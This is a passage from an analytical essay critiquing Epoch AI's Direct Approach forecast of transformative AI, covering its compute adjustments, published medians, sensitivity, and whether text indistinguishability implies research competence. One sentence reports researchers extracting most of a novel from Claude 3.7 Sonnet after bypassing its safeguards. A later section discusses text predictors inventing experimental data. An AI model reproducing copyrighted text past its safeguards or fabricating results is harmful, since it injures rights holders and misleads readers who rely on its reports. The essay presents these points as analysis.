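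The choice of rate makes little difference to near-term dates. If the central run uses a rate of 0.23 instead of 0.4 and keeps the same multiplier, effective compute passes 3 × 10^31 FLOP in 2031 instead of 2030.

### The update on what has not happened

The raw distribution gives some probability to requirements below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs when Epoch AI built the model. If so little compute were enough, transformative AI would probably have arrived already. Epoch AI therefore uses Bayes' rule to reduce the probability of low requirements.

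Epoch AI assumes that training with the required amount of compute brings transformative AI after a year on average, and that using more or less compute makes its arrival more or less likely. If the requirement is T and developers are training at C, the expected number of arrivals per year is (C/T)^0.3. The observed history is eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. A simpler version would rule out every requirement below 10^25 FLOP.

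For a requirement of 10^25, the expected number of arrivals over this history is about 0.03 + 0.50 + 1 = 1.53. The chance of seeing none is e^−1.53, or 22 per cent, so the update multiplies the weight on that requirement by 0.22. The same calculation multiplies the weight on 10^23 by 0.002, the weight on 10^27 by 0.68 and the weight on 10^30 by 0.95. The update then scales all the weights back up so that they total 1.

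This adjustment is sound because a forecast should not put probability on something that has already failed to happen. Making the update gradual allows for the time developers may need to find the right use of their compute. The exponent of 0.3 is arbitrary, but Epoch AI uses it only to set how smooth the update is. The history is now out of date, though adding later years would change little. For example, two more years at 10^26 FLOP would remove about another 12 per cent of the weight on a requirement of 10^30.

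### The compression by 5/7

Epoch AI's other adjustment is much harder to defend. The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, while a forecast needs an estimate of the compute that will actually be enough. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remain the dominant approach. The simulation therefore moves every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping 5/7 of the distance in orders of magnitude:

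new exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (old exponent − 25)

A requirement of 10^32 falls to 10^30, and one of 10^39 falls to 10^35. The central requirement falls from 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31, a factor of nearly 400, so the central run reaches it in 2030 instead of 2034.

Epoch AI is right to adjust the upper bound downward, since the true value can't be above it, but it gives no derivation of the fraction 5/7. The formula also makes the discount larger for higher requirements, taking two orders of magnitude off 10^32 and four off 10^39. The discount falls to zero at the size of the largest training run of 2023, and there is no obvious reason why any waste from imitation should stop at that size.

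The compression also turns the date into a best guess, so the actual arrival could come later even if every premise is true. Without the compression, the date is the latest by which developers should have enough compute, if the premises hold.

### The published dates

Epoch's method has produced medians from 2029 to 2054 in different versions.

| Version | Median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
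| Interactive model, 2023, as Hadshar ran it | 2036 | | 70% | 80% |
| Interactive model, as reported in January and May 2024 | 2033 | | | 79% |
| Interactive model, current page | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |
| Notebook, original scaling law | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 83% |
| Notebook, refitted scaling law | 2044 | 19% | 62% | 89% |

The first row comes from Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024), an article for *Time*, reported the median of 2033, and Convergence Analysis reported the same figure that May. Both reported a 10 per cent chance by 2025, a figure that is still on the current page.

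Epoch AI's update log has no entry that accounts for the move from 2033 to 2029. Its last entry, from March 2024, only records that the page is no longer interactive. The largest recorded change to an input dates from October 2023, when Epoch AI raised the range for spending growth from between 34 and 91 per cent a year to between 146 and 246 per cent. The central run offers a possible explanation for the sequence of medians:

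| Spending growth | Compression by 5/7 | Year in the central run | Similar published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older range | No | 2036 | 2036 |
| Newer range | No | 2034 | 2033 |
| Older range | Yes | 2032 | |
| Newer range | Yes | 2030 | 2029 |

On this reading, faster spending moved the median from 2036 to 2033, and the compression moved it to 2029. The probabilities for 2100 are also consistent with this. Spending reaches its ceiling long before 2100 in nearly every run, so faster growth should barely change the probability, and the two earlier figures were 80 and 79 per cent. Lower requirements should raise it, and the current figure is 91 per cent. However, the log records a change of this kind in July 2023, and that date counts against this explanation. Some of the agreement may also be luck, because a run with central inputs need not match the median of a simulation.

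By contrast, an entry from January 2024 describes a change that can only make the median later. Epoch AI had been showing the distribution on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, and dropping that assumption leaves some runs without a date.

The higher range for spending is questionable. Epoch AI first used the trend for the very largest training runs, whose cost grew by between 26 and 151 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022, and then decided that the trend for all significant runs was a better guide. The wider trend is based on more data, but the date depends on the largest run, and the average cost can rise faster than the maximum while smaller projects catch up.

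Convergence Analysis suspects that the notebook differs from the page in how it generates the requirements as well as in its guesses, so the two sets of dates are not directly comparable. In the notebook, however, replacing only the scaling law can move the median by ten years.

### How sensitive the date is

While the model was still interactive, Convergence Analysis changed one guess at a time, starting from the median of 2033.

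| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| Slowdown factor between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Required horizon ten times longer | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

Changes in the other direction had much less effect, and the earliest median they could produce was 2025. Convergence Analysis attributes this to the update, which nearly rules out requirements below 10^25 FLOP. The ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress also contribute. A tenfold longer horizon raises the requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude before any compression. Effective compute could grow that much in seven years at the early rate, but would take about 14 years after spending levelled off, and longer once algorithmic progress did too.

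None of these changes is extreme. Ten papers is a reasonable horizon for someone who thinks a scientist's ability shows over several projects. A slowdown factor between 2 and 5 would be much too low for ordinary readers, but a practised reader with a good detector may come much closer to the ideal judge than Epoch's staff assumed. The median of 2029 therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, and no experiment has settled that choice.

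### Forecasters' inputs

Hadshar replaced some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had exceptional forecasting records, and 89 experts, about a third of whom worked in fields unrelated to AI or catastrophic risk.

| | Epoch's inputs in 2023 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
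| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude per year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth made the largest difference to the date, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Some forecasters thought training costs had already levelled off at around $10 million. Others expected a shortage of text to keep models small, or cheaper chips to offset the demand for larger models.

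The comparison exaggerates the disagreement about spending. Hadshar calculated the forecasters' growth rates from their predictions for 2024 and 2050, and spending in Epoch's simulation would often reach its ceiling within that period. Someone who expected spending to rise from $60 million in 2024 to Epoch's central ceiling in 2050 would be predicting average growth of only about 38 per cent a year, even if they expected much faster growth early on. That is still far above the forecasters' figures.

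The forecasters also gave their own probabilities for transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output rising at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year. The superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent and the experts 16 per cent, whereas the model gives 53 per cent with the superforecasters' inputs and 65 per cent with the experts'. These inputs already assume slow growth in spending and algorithms, so the forecasters must doubt some other part of the model, such as the compute requirement or the step from enough compute to rapid economic growth.

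Besiroglu told Henshall that Epoch's own researchers tend to expect slower progress than the model suggests. Epoch AI describes the output as an illustration of what extrapolation predicts, separate from the researchers' overall views.

### Why Liu's answer was 200 years of world output

Liu used the same mathematics and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not be a scaled-up GPT, because a GPT that could write a paper without being detected as a machine would cost about 200 years of world output. He added that if humanity devoted half of its output to the project, and output grew by 2 per cent a year, accumulating the money would take 110 years, until 2133.

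His requirement of two billion times GPT-4's training compute is 4 × 10^34 FLOP, only a few times more than the 10^34 that Epoch's central guesses give before compression. His slowdown factor of 10 raises the requirement, but his shorter horizon offsets most of that. His price for compute, which assumes that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, is lower than Epoch's. At Epoch's 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, the same run would cost over 800 years of world output.

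The conclusions differ because Liu holds prices and algorithms at their 2023 levels. In the central run, a dollar buys about 370 times more operations in 2035 than in 2023, and better algorithms make each operation about 1,500 times more effective. These two changes cut the cost of Liu's model from $10^17, at Epoch's price, to about $170 billion, just under the spending ceiling for 2035.

If hardware improves but algorithms do not, the cost in 2035 is still about $270 trillion, roughly two years of world output. So, given his other assumptions, Liu is right that nobody will reach AGI in the next decade by enlarging an unchanged GPT-4. But he lists better architecture and better data among the things that could change this, and Epoch counts such improvements as algorithmic progress. After a decade of that progress, a model could still be an autoregressive text predictor. Many people would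 call such a model a scaled-up GPT, and much of the disagreement is about whether the term covers it.

### Barnett's own estimate

Barnett published a personal forecast in May 2023. His distribution for the compute requirement is centred on about 10^32 FLOP, using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. This is close to what the 5/7 compression gives. In the central run, effective compute passes 10^32 FLOP in 2031, but Barnett's median date for transformative AI is 2045.

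Most of the 14-year gap comes from things the simulation omits. Barnett expected transformative AI within 15 years if there were no major delays or disasters, then moved his median later to allow for regulation, war and the possibility that his whole framework is wrong. He also lowered the chance of an early date because robotics had made little progress and most work has a physical component. His definition is also more demanding. The simulation records a date when developers can afford the training run, while Barnett's test requires a 30 per cent jump in world output or energy use, or a catastrophe.

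His distribution peaks in 2029 and has a long tail. He gave transformative AI an 18 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, 34 per cent before 2035, 54 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. He had raised the first figure after criticism, having decided that his earlier estimate was unrealistically low.

He put the chance of transformative AI within four years at about 1 per cent, partly because hardware was limited. He estimated that all the world's AI chips could perform at most 10^22 operations per second, and he used 10^15 operations per second for the human brain. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, those chips could run about 10 million artificial workers, compared with a human workforce of around 3 billion. A new chip factory takes about three years to build. These hardware limits are a good argument against an immediate jump in world output but a weaker one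 against an early date for the ability itself, and even 10 million artificial researchers would be a very large addition to science.

Barnett also noted that the simulation's dates could be too late, because it extends past trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and AI that automates part of the economy could speed up all three. In a model by Tom Davidson that includes this feedback, full automation came around 2040, compared with 2053 when the effects of partial automation were left out.

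### What can be scored so far

The model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025, and that date has passed. World output has not jumped, and nothing else suggests that an industrial revolution has begun. Epoch AI's definition concerns what AI could do if widely deployed, but the scale of change it requires makes it hard to argue that a model of 2025 qualified and firms failed to use it. An event with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, so the miss counts only slightly against the model. Barnett gave a 1 per cent chance for the four years to May 2027. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by then either, he will have assigned 99 per cent to the outcome and the model 90 per cent, so the evidence would favour him by a factor of only 1.1.

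The inputs make sharper predictions. For the largest training run of 2026, they imply very different costs:

| Source of the inputs | Cost of the largest run in 2026 | Physical compute at the central hardware price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, newer spending range | $1.6 billion | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Epoch, older spending range | $260 million | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | $67 million to $86 million | about 10^26 FLOP |
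| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | $40 million to $43 million | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

If Epoch's guess that GPT-4 cost $61 million is roughly right, the superforecasters' figures were too low almost from the start, because the largest run in 2023 had already cost more than their inputs imply for 2026. Choosing between Epoch's two ranges is harder. Leading developers seldom publish the cost or compute of their largest runs, so any score has to rely on outside estimates. A sixfold difference in cost should be large enough to show up in those estimates.

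The forecast of algorithmic progress is even harder to check. The simulation projects that the training compute needed to reach a given loss will fall sixfold between 2023 and 2026. But developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning, which can make them much better at a task without making them better at predicting text. A large gain in usefulness is therefore not direct evidence that the projected rate was right.

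With the refitted scaling law, a model needs about 4 × 10^28 effective FLOP to write a single paper that a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 cannot tell from human writing. The central run passes that amount in 2027, which would allow a stronger test of the whole method. If a model with that much effective compute, trained only to predict text, cannot write such a paper, then the scaling law or the slowdown factor is wrong. If it can write the paper but still cannot do research, then the horizon or the premises that connect text to ability are wrong.

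The dates will be easier to compare by 2030. Epoch's current page puts the probability of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2025 and 57 per cent by 2030. Since it had not arrived by 2025, someone who trusts the simulation should now put the probability of arrival by 2030 at about 52 per cent. If it has not arrived by then, the result will favour Barnett's distribution by roughly two to one, because the original probability of that outcome was about 82 per cent in Barnett's distribution and 43 per cent on Epoch's page.

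## Whether indistinguishable text proves competence

The Direct Approach assumes that indistinguishable text proves competence. The argument is that a judge could use any defect in a model's papers to tell them apart from a scientist's. For example, if a model's proofs contained false steps more often than a scientist's, a judge who checked every step would eventually notice the difference. The argument covers only defects that a reader could find.

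*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version of this argument. It treats a judge as a yes-or-no test on a stretch of k tokens. The test's advantage, a, is the difference between how often it returns "yes" on the model's text and on human text. Making the text it flags less likely lowers the model's loss by at least a²/4k per token. A model whose loss can fall no further therefore has no defects that such a test could detect.

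This supports the premise, because a test can check for correctness as well as style. If a small program can check the steps of a calculation, and the training text contains only correct calculations, then a model that passes that program's test must usually calculate correctly. But the theorem covers only testing programs up to a fixed size, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The proof also lets the network's running time grow faster than exponentially with k, so it does not show that a model that is practical to run would pass the test over a whole paper.

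### Any judge, or one slow reader

The argument requires a model that no judge can detect, a much higher standard than fooling most people for a short time. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. That would be a very low standard for competence. Jones and Bergen's interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 only 27 per cent of the time when it played a laconic teenager, but that result is weak evidence about its ability to do research.

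Barnett and Besiroglu also cite Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), which sets a much higher standard. Harnad imagines a pen-pal we have corresponded with for a lifetime but never met. We would not doubt that this person had a mind, so he thinks it would be arbitrary to doubt that a machine had one if its letters were equally convincing. The machine has to convince any judge for a lifetime, and Harnad sees no scientific interest in fooling some judges some of the time. He was writing about minds, but meeting his standard would also be good evidence of competence, since judges would have decades to notice a serious weakness.

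The forecast's worked example requires much less: a judge 53 times slower than the ideal one and a single paper of 5,600 tokens. This allows the model a reducible loss of 0.022 nats per token. At that loss, an ideal judge would gain about 122 nats of evidence from the paper, enough for odds of 10^53 to 1 that the model wrote it, yet the text would still count as indistinguishable in the forecast.

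Stricter tests require far more compute. The last row of this table is based on a pen-pal who writes one 500-word letter a week for fifty years, or about 1.7 million tokens in total.

| Judge | Text | Reducible loss allowed, nats per token | Compute by the refitted scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 times slower than ideal | One paper | 0.022 | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Ideal | One paper | 0.0004 | about 10^38 FLOP |
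| Ideal | Fifty years of letters | 0.0000013 | about 10^52 FLOP |

The last figure is a hundred billion times the compute in Cotra's highest anchor, which covers the whole of evolution. A forecast based on Harnad's standard would give a safe upper bound but not a useful date. *Peeking behind the screen* makes a similar complaint about Turing's test, comparing it to a test of strength that uses a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who passed would be strong, but nobody ever would pass. The article argues that only something that has a human body and has lived a human life could pass a rigorous Turing test.

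Barnett and Besiroglu therefore have good reason to use a weaker test, but passing it no longer guarantees competence. A model with a serious defect can pass if the particular judge would not notice the defect in the length of text tested.

### A fatal error once in a thousand tokens

Suppose that scientists make a fatal error, one that invalidates the whole paper, once per 10,000 tokens. A model makes one every 1,000 tokens and otherwise writes exactly as they do. This defect adds to the reducible loss

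0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 0.0007 nats per token

A 5,600-token paper written by the scientists has a 0.9999^5600, or 57 per cent, chance of containing no fatal error. For a paper written by the model, the chance is 0.999^5600, or 0.4 per cent, which is about one paper in 270.

That difference in usefulness is enormous, but it accounts for only about a thirtieth of the 0.022 nats that the forecast allows. A judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need more than 30 papers to detect it by the usual rule. Fatal errors appear in 43 per cent of the scientists' papers and 99.6 per cent of the model's, so a test for them has an advantage of 0.57. Cao and Vempala's theorem then guarantees only that fixing the defect would lower the loss by at least 0.000014 nats per token. So the defect does affect the loss, as the premise requires, but too little for anyone to notice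 it in a forecast based on the average.

The error rates are invented, but the problem is general. The loss is an average over all tokens, while a paper's value can depend on a handful of them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) describes scientific writing as having strong connections within each paragraph and only a few between distant passages, such as those that keep the argument consistent. If so, a model could get most of the text right and still get those few connections wrong. However, Majumdar's measurements used 32-token stretches of code, arithmetic problems, news and stories, not scientific papers.

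He also argues that errors compound, because a model bases each later token on text that already contains the mistake. This would not change the 0.4 per cent, which depends only on whether a first error occurs, but it would make a flawed paper harder to repair, because more of the later text would depend on the error.

### Whether an expert would catch the errors

A defender of the forecast can reply that experts look for fatal errors. Suppose an expert catches every one and knows how often scientists and the model make them. The model's papers contain an average of 5.6 fatal errors, and scientists' papers 0.56. If the expert attributes every paper with three or more fatal errors to the model, the expert will be right about 95 per cent of the time after reading one paper, so the model will fail the test, as it should.

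This expert is very different from Barnett and Besiroglu's inattentive reader, who notices a random fraction of the evidence. With a slowdown factor of 53, that reader would notice a fatal error in only about one in ten of the model's papers.

The reply is compatible with a large slowdown factor if the factor averages an expert's great skill at finding errors with near-blindness to faint statistical clues. At the forecast's target loss, a paper contains about 122 nats of evidence, and fatal errors account for fewer than 4 of them if a scientist wrote the paper. Someone who caught every fatal error and missed everything else would have a slowdown factor of about 32, well within the range that Epoch's staff considered likely.

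But the factor would then depend on what kinds of defects a model still had, so it would not be the constant that the forecast assumes. If training improved a model's style but left its fatal errors alone, the total evidence would shrink but the expert would find as much as before, so the factor would fall. If training removed the fatal errors first, the factor would rise. To forecast when a model could fool this expert, we would need to know how quickly fatal errors become rarer as compute grows, which we cannot learn from the average loss.

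Even an expert who finds every error may be too lenient if the test is only one paper long. If a model makes fatal errors at five times the scientists' rate but is otherwise identical to them, the expert gains about 0.0004 nats per token from its writing and needs about 5,700 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1. The model just passes a one-paper test, although only 6 per cent of its papers are sound. With Epoch's median horizon of about 21,000 tokens, a model could pass with nearly three times the scientists' error rate, and about a fifth of its papers would be sound. This is a good argument for Convergence Analysis' suggestion that the judge read a larger body of work, since people who differ several-fold in reliability can look alike over one paper.

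An error in a text also doesn't prove that a machine wrote it. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the answer comes back as 105,621, which is 100 too low. People often make slips like that, so the mistake is hardly evidence that a machine answered. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A judge trying to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text may therefore excuse a mistake that would matter a great deal to someone who had to rely on the text.

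The premise is most convincing where mistakes are easy to check, as in arithmetic or computer code. Majumdar's collection of benchmark results is consistent with this. On the mathematics tests where models have stopped improving, their best scores are almost perfect, while on most writing tests they have levelled off well below the maximum. However, developers also train models directly on problems with checkable answers, so these scores do not show what text prediction achieves by itself. Writing scores also depend on the grader's taste, and a perfect score may not be possible.

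### Output without ability

A different objection is that a system might produce the right text without having the ability that people would need to write it. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives its next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but it only looks up replies, so Block concluded that it has no intelligence.

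Nobody could build Block's machine for scientific papers. If human text has an entropy of 1.82 nats per token, as the refitted scaling law implies, there are around 10^4,400 typical papers of 5,600 tokens, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A real model can't store a table that large, so it has to generate text from patterns it learned in training. Block's machine is therefore a weak objection to a forecast about models that developers can train, although it is a strong objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. The forecast also doesn't depend on the model being intelligent in Block's sense. A table that held the right answer to every research question, even though someone would have to do all the research before filling it in, would transform science.

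Cao and Vempala describe an easily built generator that writes true sentences of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". It picks the primes first, multiplies them together and then writes the sentence. Its output looks like evidence of great ability because finding the prime factors of a large number is very hard, but the generator cannot factor a number that someone else has chosen.

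A judge could expose the generator by asking about a different number, but the Direct Approach's judge only reads. Liu deliberately leaves questions out of his version of the test. Turing thought questions were important, and compared his game to an oral examination, which can show whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Ordinary users tend to converse with a language model and accept what it says, while an expert may probe for the abilities it lacks. A reader of a finished paper can examine it closely but cannot question its author.

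Part of this problem goes away because a language model writes from left to right, so it has to write the number before the factors. Cao and Vempala show that such models will fail when the number is large enough, assuming that factoring is as hard as mathematicians believe. They also compare how the model and people continue the same human-written opening, so if the opening poses a problem, the model has to solve it. But the openings come from existing text, so this tests the problems that people usually write about, which may not include the one a laboratory needs to solve next.

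Models can also reproduce books from their training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, short passages from books and calculated the probability that each model would continue them word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but the largest models had not memorised most of the books. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) extracted text from commercial models by giving them the start of a book and repeatedly asking for more. They recovered nearly all of that novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing its safeguards, and more than 70 per cent of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. GPT-4.1 stopped producing the text after about 4 per cent.

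A judge who did not recognise a recited novel would have no reason to suspect a machine, since the text is as good as the original. But reciting a novel does not show that a model could write one. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore require the model's long outputs to be new. Their example is a large new body of code that resembles the projects on GitHub in every relevant way, including whether it compiles into a working program.

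The mathematics of the forecast already excludes a model that only recites. If a model picked one of the world's 120 million papers at random and copied it out, an ideal judge would identify it after about a dozen tokens, because the model is far more likely than a person to produce those exact words. The model would also have a huge loss on any paper it had not stored. A human judge with no search engine, though, might never notice. Measuring the loss on new text therefore guards against recitation better than asking people to read the model's output.

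### Restatement and discovery

A paper can be new without containing a discovery. Important papers usually depart from earlier ones, and a commenter on Barnett's announcement worried that his formula might measure only the ability to restate known things coherently. Another commenter distinguished knowing how to do many things from being able to work out how to do something unfamiliar. He suggested testing for the second ability by giving a model only the information Newton had before he found his laws of motion, and seeing whether it could reach equivalent insights.

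A model's failure to make discoveries could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that one human paper in a thousand is a breakthrough, and that a model matches the other 999 perfectly but never writes a breakthrough. The model is then 1/0.999 times as likely as a person to write any given ordinary paper. Each paper therefore provides about 0.001 nats of evidence, and an ideal judge would have to read about 2,300 of them to reach odds of 10 to 1 that the model wrote them. Epoch's staff did not seriously consider any horizon close to that long.

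Whether this damages the forecast depends on where the benefits of science come from. If most of them come from steady, routine work, a model that could do 99.9 per cent of that work might still transform the economy. It would also leave human scientists more time for the rest. If progress depends mainly on rare breakthroughs, the model could pass the test but change much less.

Some judges might even prefer restatement to original work. Mahoney (1999) considered a judge who estimates how people write and picks the less surprising text as the human one. A machine can beat this judge by always giving the most likely response, even if the judge's estimate is perfect. In the toy language of "sat", "ran" and "slept", a machine that always writes "sat" has an average surprise of 0.693 nats, compared with 1.040 for a person, so the judge picks the machine. An ideal judge would not make this mistake,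 because it would also know how the machine writes. But a reader who expects human papers to be conventional could easily mistake an original one for a machine's.

Barnett's reply to this objection relied partly on new poems written by GPT-3.5, which are fairly weak evidence because a poem can be new without solving any problem. His general point, that models learn the methods behind human writing, is stronger. A model that predicts the steps of a proof well has probably learned something about which steps are valid, and it may be able to combine those steps in ways that don't appear in its training text.

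Since then, there has been clearer evidence that models can imitate human text than that imitation leads to discovery. For example, the retrained GPT-4o that did so well in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment was copying the styles of established authors. AI-written research papers are more relevant to the forecast, but today's leading models have been through post-training, much of which rewards correct answers directly. If one of them makes a discovery, we cannot conclude that matching human text would have been enough to produce it.

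Researchers could test Barnett's reply more directly with a version of the Newton experiment. They would train a model only to predict text written before a certain date, give it problems that were open at the time, and see whether it found any of the solutions that scientists published later. If they repeated this with models of different sizes, they could also see whether discoveries became more common as the reducible loss fell.

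## Whether producing the output amounts to doing the work

The Direct Approach treats writing a scientific paper as a stand-in for all the work behind it, including forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and collecting data. It would therefore need another premise to forecast anything about the economy, even if a model's papers were as good as a scientist's in every way a reader could detect. Barnett defended this substitution by arguing that a good, honest paper presumably comes from a process that performs all those steps reliably.

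That inference is fair if the paper is honest, but the forecast's judge decides by reading the paper and can't tell from the text alone whether it is honest.

### Data that a reader cannot check

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* concerns a paper of this kind. After an internal review, the university declared it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, and asked a preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, reports that a Princeton student says she did not conduct the experiments described in her retracted paper. Unlike a university, which can question an author and ask for the records, an ordinary reader has only the text.

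Someone who only reads a paper can miss strong evidence about whether a scientist or a model wrote it. Suppose the paper reports 20 measurements, each of which could have been any of 100 equally likely values. A model that has run no experiment fills in values with the right frequencies. Its reducible loss on those numbers is zero, as it is for an invented football score, so even the ideal judge learns nothing from reading them. If a judge instead repeats the measurements with exact instruments, a scientist's numbers will always match the new ones, while an invented number will match one time in 100. Each match therefore adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence for a scientist, and all 20 together add 92 nats. If the model wrote the paper, the first number checked has a 99% chance of not matching.

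The scaling law measures loss on text alone, so it leaves out evidence from outside the text. A commenter on Barnett's announcement suggested that a model that could look at the world might follow a different scaling law, and that some of the "irreducible" loss might then become reducible. Barnett largely agreed, since he was trying to predict reliable reasoning and accepted that science takes more than that.

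A forecaster could repair the premise by having the judge inspect the laboratory as well as the paper. The model would then need a laboratory, and a scaling law fitted to web pages and books does not estimate how much compute such a model would take.

### The work that a paper leaves out

A paper also leaves out most of the thinking that went into it. Researchers rarely publish their abandoned drafts and failed experiments, so a model that learns from papers is trained mainly on finished accounts.

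The worked example shows how severe the omission could be. Under the refitted scaling law, the model that can write one convincing paper has about 22 trillion parameters. It performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 2.5 × 10^17 operations for a paper of 5,600 tokens. By Barnett's figure of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain, that is about four minutes of thought. If the brain's true figure were a thousand times lower, it would be about three days. Training has already given the model the results of a great deal of earlier thinking, but anything new in the paper has to come from this computation, and the model has to state the findings in the abstract, before it has written the rest.

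Current systems get around this by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model worked for about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

Extending the required horizon to include all this hidden work seems too strict, because nobody needs a model's notes to look human as long as they lead to a sound result. If the notes behind a paper were a hundred times as long as the paper, and the judge had to be unable to tell any of them from a scientist's, the requirement in the worked example would rise from 4 × 10^28 to about 7 × 10^39 FLOP, close to what Barnett considered a hard upper bound. The more serious problem is that the notes are mostly missing from the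 training text, so a low loss on finished papers is weak evidence that a model has learned the part of research that papers leave out.

### Models that take their own actions as evidence

An experimenter acts, sees what happens and decides what to do next. A model that has only learned to predict records of this process can make mistakes when it has to act for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows this with a simple game.

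Suppose one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of many such games, but the recordings don't include what the expert knows. The model is still a perfectly good predictor. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert opens one, and then correctly predicts a prize.

Then the model plays the game itself. It has no information, so it picks a box at random. In every recording the open box held the prize, so it is now certain of winning, although its real chance is 1/2. With θ for the location of the prize and a for the box it chose, the model uses

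P(θ = a | a) = 1

when it should use

P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose without the expert's information, so the action is no evidence of where the prize is.

In a longer game, this mistake can make the model persist with a bad choice. Suppose a player repeatedly pulls one of five levers. The best lever pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull of a lever multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any given other lever, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A pull that pays nothing also divides those odds by 3, so they double even after a failed pull. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, this model settled on a wrong lever twice. A model that learned only from the payouts found the best lever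 every time.

Scientific writing is prone to the same error. In published papers, a sentence reporting that a drug lowered blood pressure is good evidence that someone ran a trial and got that result. The sentence is no evidence when the model wrote it, but a pure text predictor continues as though the trial had happened and adds a matching table and discussion. A text predictor without a laboratory will tend to invent data by default, whereas a scientist has to decide to do so.

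Ortega and colleagues point out that this bias remains however flexible the model is and however much data it has, so it would persist even at a reducible loss of zero. Their solution is to let the model act during training while an expert shows what they would have done at each step. Recorded text cannot provide that, because it contains only what the expert did following their own earlier actions.

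They expect the effect to be negligible where observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. A programmer who runs faulty code, for instance, gets an error message that outweighs any earlier belief that the code was right. In 2023, another commenter on Barnett's announcement made a related prediction, which looks good in late 2026, that code and mathematics would advance ahead of other fields because it is easier there to let models act and learn from the results.

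### Small errors over a long task

A research project has many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct its mistakes. It completes t steps without error with probability p^t, so the number of steps it can complete half the time is

ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that is 99 per cent accurate on each step has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this supports scaling, because a gain that looks tiny on a short test can make a model capable of much longer tasks.

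The formula assumes that a mistake does not make later steps harder. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, dropped that assumption and derived a bound on the cost of mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length. A model that copies an expert learns only from situations the expert got into. After a mistake it may face one that the expert never met, and in the worst case it never finds its way back. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the expert's path at each step, this is the average number of steps it spends off the path:

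| Length of task | If it never recovers | If it recovers after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 368 | 1 |

The longer task has ten times as many steps, but the model that never recovers loses 75 times as many.

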